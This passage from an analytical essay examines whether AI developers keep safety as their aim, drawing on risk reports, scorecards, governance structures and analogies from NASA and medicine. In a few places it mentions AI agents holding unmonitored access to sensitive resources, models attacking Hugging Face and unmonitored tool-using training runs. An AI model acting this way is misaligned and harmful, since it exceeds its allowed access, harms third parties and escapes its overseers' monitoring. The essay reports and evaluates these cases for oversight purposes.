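METR has reached similar verdicts before and since. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was very low and recommended changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, after getting much more access, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again accepted that the risk was low but found it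 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and had updated the one for automated research since its previous report.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and embedded evaluators can see evidence that the public cannot. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR thought was open to several interpretations.

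Anthropic's reports do disclose failures, however. The company said in August that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that detect requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised an earlier risk rating as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other embarrassing problems in the August report, including agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that wanted its reports only to reassure would have had good reason to leave these out.

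### Whether a document ever changed a release

A candid report does not necessarily affect decisions. The August report covered February to July, so it came too late to change the release of models already in use, although it could affect the next ones. Anthropic also describes a review that takes place before its staff start using a new model. A record of which models were held back at this review, and what changed before they passed, would be better evidence of its value than a description of the procedure.

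Some safety documents would not stop a company from doing anything, even if everyone followed them. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nathan Calvin objects that Anthropic has a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules about using models inside the company. Dario Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

A safety document can influence a company's work even if it has never delayed a release. Engineers may fix problems early because they know a review is coming, and some models pose little risk. In those cases, the company should be able to show which test results would have stopped a launch, that it chose them beforehand, and that some early versions failed. If it can't, the approvals might only mean that the standard was too low to matter.

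OpenAI's handling of Astra passes much of this test. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, about a week after the reported closure of the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later confirmed the "Critical" rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

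The delay had other causes besides the framework. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, so some activity it now considered risky had gone unmonitored. Public embarrassment may have made managers more willing to accept the delay. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It did not say when it had planned to release Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how long the framework delayed the release.

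## Warning signs and how well they work

OpenAI's delay of Astra is informative because the company lost time and probably sales. A company that cared only about sales could have said that safety comes first without giving anything up. The table ranks six signs of whether an organisation still pursues its stated aim, starting with the one that would require the greatest sacrifice to fake.

| Sign | What it can show | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
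|---|---|---|---|
| Which side wins when aim and means conflict | What managers put first | Insiders, and outsiders if the company discloses the choice | The company may publicise cheap sacrifices and hide the ones it refused to make |
| What decides promotions and releases | What the company rewards | Staff and managers | Written criteria may differ from actual decisions |
| Whether bad news reaches those who decide | Whether managers knew enough to act | Staff, directors, embedded evaluators | A reporting channel may exist that nobody dares to use |
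| Reasons given by people who leave | Disputes the company keeps private | Anyone, if they speak | Contracts silence some people, and others have grievances |
| Share of staff, money and computing power | How the aim fares against other work | Managers, and outsiders if the company publishes it | The company can relabel other work |
| Wording of the aim | What the company wants people to expect of it | Anyone | New words are free |

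The ranking is based on argument. To test it, researchers would have to follow a group of companies from their founding and record which warning signs appeared before any of them lost their stated aims.

### Signs that depend on particular decisions

A company can earn a reputation for sacrifice by giving up things it hardly wanted, so an observer needs to know how much the company lost by its decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI had paused some training and that Anthropic saw no need to. The pause does not show that OpenAI cared more about safety, because OpenAI was dealing with its models' attack on Hugging Face, and outsiders did not know how much either company would have lost by pausing.

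Promotions reveal a company's priorities over a longer period. If it keeps promoting managers who launch on time and passing over those who delay a launch for safety, its staff will learn that it puts schedule ahead of safety, even if its handbook says otherwise. But a few promotions prove little, because the managers who launched on time may have been better at their jobs. Rules about who approves a release are easier to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the group that advises them on safety. A record of how often they have done so would be much stronger evidence of their priorities.

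Bad news can circulate widely without changing a decision. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a November Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The debates suggest that staff can voice such worries to each other, but they do not show whether the worries reach the people who approve releases. People who talk to journalists may also be unusually worried.

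People who leave can speak more freely, but they do not always give their real reasons. Joseph Rotblat had to hide his from his colleagues when he left the Manhattan Project. Today a contract can also keep people from speaking openly. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. Silence from former employees is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A public resignation that costs someone valuable shares is stronger evidence of a sincere objection, though that person can still be wrong about the company.

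### Counts and shares

Suppose a developer has 200 employees, 20 of whom work on safety. A few years later it has 1,000, 40 of whom work on safety.

share before = 20 ÷ 200 = 10 per cent

share after = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4 per cent

share of added posts = (40 − 20) ÷ (1,000 − 200) = 2.5 per cent

The company and a critic can both be right when the company says its safety staff has doubled and the critic says their share of all employees has fallen from 10% to 4%. The number of safety staff is evidence of capacity. If it takes ten people to examine a model before release, the company could once examine two models at a time and can now examine four. The share is better evidence of influence, because each safety employee used to have nine colleagues doing other work and now has 24. The share of new posts that went to safety is the best evidence of recent priorities.

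None of these figures shows that growth has replaced safety as the aim. Most of the new employees may work in sales or customer support. If the safety staff are all researchers, and the company had 100 researchers at first and has 200 now, safety staff made up a fifth of the researchers at both dates. The company could also bring safety staff back to 10 per cent of all employees by reclassifying 60 content moderators as safety staff, without changing anyone's work.

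Outsiders can rarely make even this calculation. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five that returned its survey, only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how big they were.

Figures for computing power are equally hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its research computing in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week may not be typical, and safety work's share of all the company's computing is smaller, because much of that computing serves customers.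 Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and the evaluators will face this problem too. Teaching a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more capable.

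The total is also growing so fast that the share spent on safety can easily fall while the amount rises. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If the total quadruples in a year, the share going to safety could halve while the amount doubles.

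### Words that change and words that disappear

Changes in wording are the easiest sign to observe but also the easiest to misread. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025, and found that talk of safety and risk dominated both. Someone who counted words would think OpenAI was preoccupied with safety, but the mission statement in its 2024 tax return no longer mentioned safety.

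Companies also describe themselves differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's share-offering prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to play these down to investors, just as it has reason to stress safety when recruiting researchers.

Observers can usually learn more when a company deletes a specific promise than when it adds a general one, because the deletion gives critics something to quote and the company must have had a reason to accept that. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development under certain conditions. These changes suggest that each company thought it might want to continue development under those conditions, but not that it has done so.

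### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

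The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work privately. Points can also be weak evidence of action, since companies that make no audio or images still earned points for watermarking, and all 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-led consortium.

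One company's score can also noticeably change an average. The study's average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is 17 per cent in its summary but 22.9 per cent in its results. The lower figure matches a score of zero for Palantir, and the higher a score of 100 per cent.

The indicator most relevant to goal displacement is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI had the highest total score but failed this indicator, so the separate scores are a better guide than the total to whether safety staff can influence decisions.

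### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies by expert judgement instead of a fixed formula. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June, including answers from five of the companies to a 35-question survey. Seven experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas, then averaged the six area scores.

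On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. OpenAI had received a C+ six months earlier, but the institute had since added two indicators and a reviewer, and either change could explain such a small difference. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is much too large to explain this way.

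Expert reviewers can notice contradictions that a checklist would miss. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers as their policies would suggest. But the reviewers depended mostly on public documents, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still take great care with its models.

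A poor grade by itself is also not evidence of goal displacement, because a company that never promised to put safety first may deserve an F without having lost any of its stated aims.

### What companies choose to study

Published papers are another indication of priorities, because researchers' time is expensive. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It used a language model to identify those on safety and reliability. After dividing credit for joint papers, it found that such work made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

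The companies appear less attentive to what happens after release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent at the universities. Six company papers concerned effects on behaviour, such as flattery or persuasion, and none examined addiction. This neglect extends beyond companies. *Brainrot* (2026) counted 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 published at leading AI venues in 2025.

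The 4 per cent figure is rough, because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for particular words. The search counted any paper that mentioned finance, even one about predicting share prices, though only 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety, and it missed studies of flattery that used none of the listed words. Companies also keep private a great deal of what they learn about released products. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to keep results from competitors. A fall in the share of published papers that are about safety could therefore mean less safety work or more secrecy.

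An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), avoided keyword errors by sorting 80 papers from three companies by hand, but it too left out unpublished research. The mix of safety research can also change while the total stays the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that, across the whole field, research on understanding models fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025. Work on attacking, defending and restricting models, and on the threats they pose, rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The shift may be a sensible response to the spread of chatbots, but a company could also prefer such work because it makes products easier to sell, and the counts cannot distinguish the two motives.

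### A scorecard from campaigners

In October 2026, a year after OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, an advocacy website called *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI's compliance with it. It concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had appointed the second of the other two, Paul Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline.

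The number of shared directors is easy to check, but the campaigners' judgement about intent is an opinion. They call the appointment last-minute, although it was made weeks before the deadline, and they say it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first. Someone who already believes this will probably treat compliance as public relations.

The verdict on safety is less reliable. It cites the closure of four safety teams, including Preparedness, without mentioning that OpenAI denies closing that one. It places Preparedness's closure just before the Hugging Face attack, while the *Financial Times* dated it to a few weeks afterwards. The scorecard is more useful as a list of documents and decisions to check than as a measurement. Its most valuable entries cover possible conflicts of interest, such as a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman,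 Greg Brockman and another director held shares.

### When the scorecard becomes the target

Companies that know how others will grade them can work on the grade, as law schools did with their rankings. In the White House study, OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators. Two of those it missed were reporting its model's limitations and reporting the uses for which the model was suitable. If it already had this information, it could have published two documents and raised its score:

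(25 + 2) ÷ 30 = 90 per cent

The model would be no safer, and the safety teams would have no more authority. Readers could still benefit by checking the new documents against the model's behaviour. Harm would come if writing the documents took staff time away from fixing faults, or if managers treated 90 per cent as proof that the faults were gone.

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to react to its index, which it describes as "creating reputational pressure". There is some evidence that they do. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. But answering the survey is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, as are signing a European code of practice and signing a set of international safety commitments. Four companies without a published safety framework received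 slightly better grades for signing such pledges.

Because the reviewers use no fixed weights, a company cannot calculate how much a new document will improve its grade. This makes the index harder to exploit than a checklist, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a grade rose because the company's conduct improved or because the reviewers changed their minds. Both scorecards also depend heavily on documents that companies write. When a company had to choose between safety and a launch, neither scorecard systematically records which it chose, though this is the evidence a company would find hardest to fake.

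## Remedies and what is known of their effects

A remedy for goal displacement has to address its cause. For example, a better test won't relieve pressure from a demanding investor, nor will a board of trustees stop a conference reviewer from wanting a higher score. AI developers have tried most of these remedies for no more than a few years, so much of the best evidence comes from older fields such as medicine and spaceflight. People can also start to maintain a remedy for its own sake.

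### Scores that are harder to chase

Developers can train a model on questions they have seen, so the makers of a benchmark can keep its questions secret and replace them regularly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on roughly 1,200 new problems written to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, which suggests that their training data had included the old ones or something very like them. The leading models of the time hardly dropped, so the new problems did not overturn the ranking at the top.

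Even when a test is secret, developers learn a little about it each time they submit a model and see its score. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so that the team learns nothing from small gains due to luck.

Keeping test questions secret also requires everyone to trust whoever holds them. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI withheld some problems, but OpenAI's rivals had no such access. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in a test. FutureHouse was able to find errors in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions.

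Singh and colleagues wanted leaderboards to publish the score of every version a company submits, including any it would rather withdraw. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27 can discount it. Medicine has a similar rule, which requires researchers to register a trial and its main outcome before they see the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compares large American heart trials from before and after registration became standard in 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Better routine care may have left less room for improvement, but the drop is so large that earlier researchers had probably often chosen their main outcome after seeing the results.

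Registration helps only if someone compares the publication with the registered plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes. Publishing a leaderboard's full list of submissions could similarly become a formality, especially if companies used their own paid voters to choose which models to submit.

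Using several measures makes it harder to raise a score by neglecting everything else, but combining them into one total reduces this advantage. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard stopped supplying figures to *U.S. News & World Report*, and dozens of others followed. The magazine gave less weight to reputation and entrance scores and more to graduates' jobs and bar examination results, which matter more to students. But it still ranked all the schools on a single list, including those that had withdrawn. Similarly, the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose would improve what a test rewards but leave developers competing on the total score.

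In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does better to weaken a reward when the measure behind it leaves out too much. In 2014 the British health service stopped paying family doctors in England for meeting twelve of its targets. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) found in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* that recorded performance fell on all twelve. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, but thyroid testing, which laboratories record automatically, fell by only 12. Much of what the payments had bought was probably record-keeping. The fall in testing suggests that some patients also lost useful care, so an employer who weakens a reward should expect to lose some real work.

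### Research assessment since the San Francisco Declaration

Universities have spent more than a decade trying to rely less on the journal impact factor, which is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive. Many committees used it to judge the scientists who published in a journal, although it is a poor guide to any one article because a few heavily cited ones usually raise the average. In December 2012, journal editors and publishers at a cell biology meeting in San Francisco drafted a declaration asking universities and funders to stop using impact factors to judge individual researchers. About 3,000 organisations have since signed it.

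Signing has changed less than its supporters hoped. For *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues read the promotion rules of 129 American and Canadian universities. Forty per cent of the research-intensive ones mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Among all the universities that mentioned it, 87 per cent supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it. Without an earlier survey for comparison, these figures cannot show whether its use had fallen. Committees may also use a metric that their rules don't mention, or ignore one that the rules recommend.

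Reformers and their colleagues also disagree about what would replace the impact factor. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the measure from hiring and promotion, about 170 Dutch academics objected in an open letter that assessment would become more arbitrary. Their worry is reasonable, because a committee without numbers can fall back on reputation and personal connections. The declaration's own aim is also easily displaced. A university can sign it to satisfy a funder without changing how its promotion committees assess people, which is an example of policy–practice decoupling.

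### Room for work that scores badly

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but not base every decision on them. Among other things, they propose that conferences rank papers in several ways and accept the best from each ranking.

| Paper | New ideas | Benchmark results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Small improvement to the leading program | 5 | 9 | 7 |
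| Another small improvement | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If a conference selects papers by their average, it accepts the two improvements. If it instead takes the top paper for new ideas and the top paper for results, it accepts the first two in the table.

Another proposed remedy is to draw lots among papers or grant applications of nearly equal quality. Reviewers short of time tend to favour work that does well on what they can check quickly, such as a benchmark score, and a lottery would not share that bias. Conferences already decide many cases almost by chance. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees independently judge about a tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Some funders have tried lotteries. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed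 applicants to a New Zealand scheme that used one for exploratory health research, and 63 per cent found it acceptable. This finding does not show whether the lottery led to better research.

Another proposal is to protect venues that judge work by other standards. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal founded in 2022, partly does this already, since its reviewers ask whether a paper's claims are correct and of interest, and do not require a record score. Lotfi and colleagues cite a formal model in which closely connected scientists agree sooner, but loosely connected ones are more likely to settle on the right answer. They also warn that benchmark standards are entering regulation, which will make them much harder to revise. A protected venue can also lose its purpose if universities start counting papers in it or if it becomes a refuge for weak work.

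Long-term funding is the remedy with the best evidence. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute long funded American biologists for five years at a time, and now funds them for seven. It lets them change direction and tolerates early failure, while ordinary federal grants are usually shorter and tied to a project. *Incentives and creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the institute's scientists with similar ones who had won early-career prizes. It estimated that the institute's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent, and of papers in the most cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The institute's scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before, as expected if they were taking more risks. The institute picks scientists it considers exceptional, so the comparison may not have removed every difference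 between the groups. Citations are also only a proxy for good science, and a funder that renewed these grants by counting papers would soon undo the benefit.

### Protecting the people who carry an aim

Selznick had watched the Tennessee Valley Authority give way to its allies, and in *Leadership in Administration* (1957) he advised leaders on how to avoid this. He argued that some values are precarious because the people responsible for them are still few, unsure of their standards, or dependent on others. He thought leaders should shield such a group from outside demands until it has trained its members and won respect, after which it needs less protection.

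In *Organizational Adaptation and Precarious Values* (1956), the sociologist Burton Clark had described what happened to adult schools in Los Angeles that lacked such protection. Their funding depended on attendance, and few officials thought adult education essential, so administrators offered whatever classes would fill and came to put enrolment ahead of educational standards. Clark studied only one school system and did not compare it with a protected one, so his study is better evidence for Selznick's account of the problem than for his remedy.

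OpenAI's Superalignment team had some of what Selznick recommended, including its own leaders and a promised share of computing power, but other people controlled the chips. A unit is shielded only if it can use its resources even when someone objects. A sheltered unit, however, may begin to defend its budget and separateness after the rest of the company has learned to do its work. Selznick gave no precise test of when a value has become secure.

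NASA tried to create this kind of independence after its second shuttle disaster. *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as they had once accepted damage to the booster seals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an engineering authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

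NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority in 2005, and its chief engineer appointed experts to rule on particular subjects. That year, Nancy Leveson and colleagues simulated the authority's future in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*. In about three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed, as waivers piled up faster than its engineers could examine them. NASA soon replaced this arrangement with one based in the engineering departments of its centres.

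In June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the *Columbia* disaster, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still damage the shuttle. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if that happened. The authority didn't stop the launch, but the objection reached the person who decided, which had not happened with *Challenger*.

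The shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing a crew. That is weaker evidence than it seems. It had lost 2 of its first 113 flights, and if the risk had not changed at all, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been:

(1 − 2/113)²² = 0.68, or 68 per cent

The US Government Accountability Office later found that the independence had weakened in places. *Human Space Exploration* (2017) reported that, in the programme building NASA's new Moon rocket and capsule, the senior engineering and safety officials also had management duties, including for cost and schedule, so they had to judge their own programme's compromises. NASA had kept the job titles but brought back the conflict of interest that the *Columbia* investigators wanted to remove.

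### Who controls the company

An engineer's veto is safe only if the company's directors uphold it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their legal structure so that someone other than investors chooses most or all of their directors. The table draws on Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
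|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation |
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority, and stockholders the rest | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders hold about half the votes |
| What directors must consider | Only the mission on safety and security; otherwise a balance | A balance of profit, the people affected and the public benefit, with no fixed weights | The interests of the corporation and its shareholders |
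| Who can enforce the mission | State attorneys general, through the foundation | Mainly stockholders | Nobody in particular |

Directors of a public benefit corporation may sacrifice profit for the public benefit but seldom have to. Under Delaware law they owe no duty to the public. Stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, but only if together they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a group would have needed $7.6 billion of shares. Since the company went public, $2 million is enough. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026) suggests that a listing weakens the incentive to put mission first but gives activists new openings, and the lower threshold is one reason to take this seriously. A lawsuit would still be hard to win, because courts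 defer to directors who act carefully and have no conflict of interest.

Non-profit control is stronger in principle, because a foundation's directors don't answer to shareholders and an attorney general can act if they neglect the mission. Foundations control many successful companies, including Hershey and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. But Fried and Reiter point out that those foundations mostly need profits to fund a school or medical research. They rarely have to give up profit for a mission, so their success is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's foundation would.

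Anthropic's trust has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, hold no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust's single share carries no right to profits but elects four of the seven directors. The arrangement is meant to let trustees balance the public's interests with those of stockholders, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), John Morley and other lawyers who advised on the design describe a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

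In practice the trust has sometimes had less power than this suggests. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and on 7 October the blogger loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had therefore gone about five months without using their right to choose a majority of the board. The trust agreement and a related voting agreement had not been published, so outsiders could not check what else might limit the trustees.

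The share offering shifted power again. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven founders now jointly own a share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders had no such extra votes before, and The Information reports in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four members in October were a health charity executive, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees,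 now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Giving founders and employees the last word is risky if the pressure to abandon a company's social aims comes partly from employees, as "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues. The article takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the same pressure from the stock market. It argues that AI companies defended themselves against ordinary shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own valuable shares and whom the company cannot do without. Superstakeholders have more power over the board than ordinary shareholders, who can only sell their shares, because engineers can resign and cloud providers can withhold their computers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within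 days after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor and cloud provider.

The article considers paying employees partly according to safety results, but notes that these results are hard to measure and that the worst harm may come long after employees have received their shares. Such pay could also give staff a reason to hide accidents. Another idea is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social aims. Investors in the company would then lose money if it failed to meet those aims, but AI developers need far more capital than buyers of such bonds have offered.

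Guardians can also harm the aim they are protecting. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales through its Israeli licensee. After boycotts, lawsuits and a sharp fall in Unilever's market value, Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where several safety-minded researchers left after the failed dismissal of Sam Altman. They consider Anthropic's failsafe a sensible protection, though they accept that it makes trustees more likely to do too little. Their argument rests on two failures among three companies, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes they discuss.

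Lévesque's conclusion that all three companies choose money over mission is wrong if taken literally. OpenAI's safety committee has obtained delays to models, and the company held back Astra. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable cost. The attorneys general also made OpenAI keep much of the non-profit control it had planned to give up.

No guardian at these three companies is known to have imposed a loss large enough to threaten the company's position without being overruled, and the one board that tried lost its seats. But these cases can't show whether governance structure matters, because all three companies need enormous sums and none is free of that pressure. It would help to compare similar decisions at companies with strong and weak guardians, including decisions that nobody leaked.

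The concessions of October 2025 suggest that guardians do better when someone outside the company can enforce their duties. Lax trustees at Anthropic face little such pressure, because only the company and its larger long-standing stockholders can sue them, and these are unlikely to object to a profitable risk. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups. A company could then no longer abolish the committee when it became inconvenient, but it could still fill it with people who never object.

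### Evaluators, whistleblowers and auditors

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the non-profit that had reviewed its risk reports, roughly the access employees have. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

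Evidence from banking shows that inspection restrains companies, at least when the inspectors have a regulator's powers. When American regulators moved a supervisory office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, most of its staff left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the savings banks it had overseen then took much greater risks. But a 2009 review of the New York Federal Reserve by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. One employee told him that this could begin within three weeks.

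METR's examiners have less power than bank examiners because they can publish a criticism but cannot order a change. They have access because Anthropic invited them, and they could lose it or soften a report to keep it. Rotating staff would help, and so would requiring evaluators to publish how many redactions and delays a company requested. The arrangements are only weeks old, so the best early sign of their value would be a published finding that a company had wanted to keep private.

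Employees often know more than any evaluator but have more to lose by speaking out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82 per cent said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties. Financial rewards encouraged reporting. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

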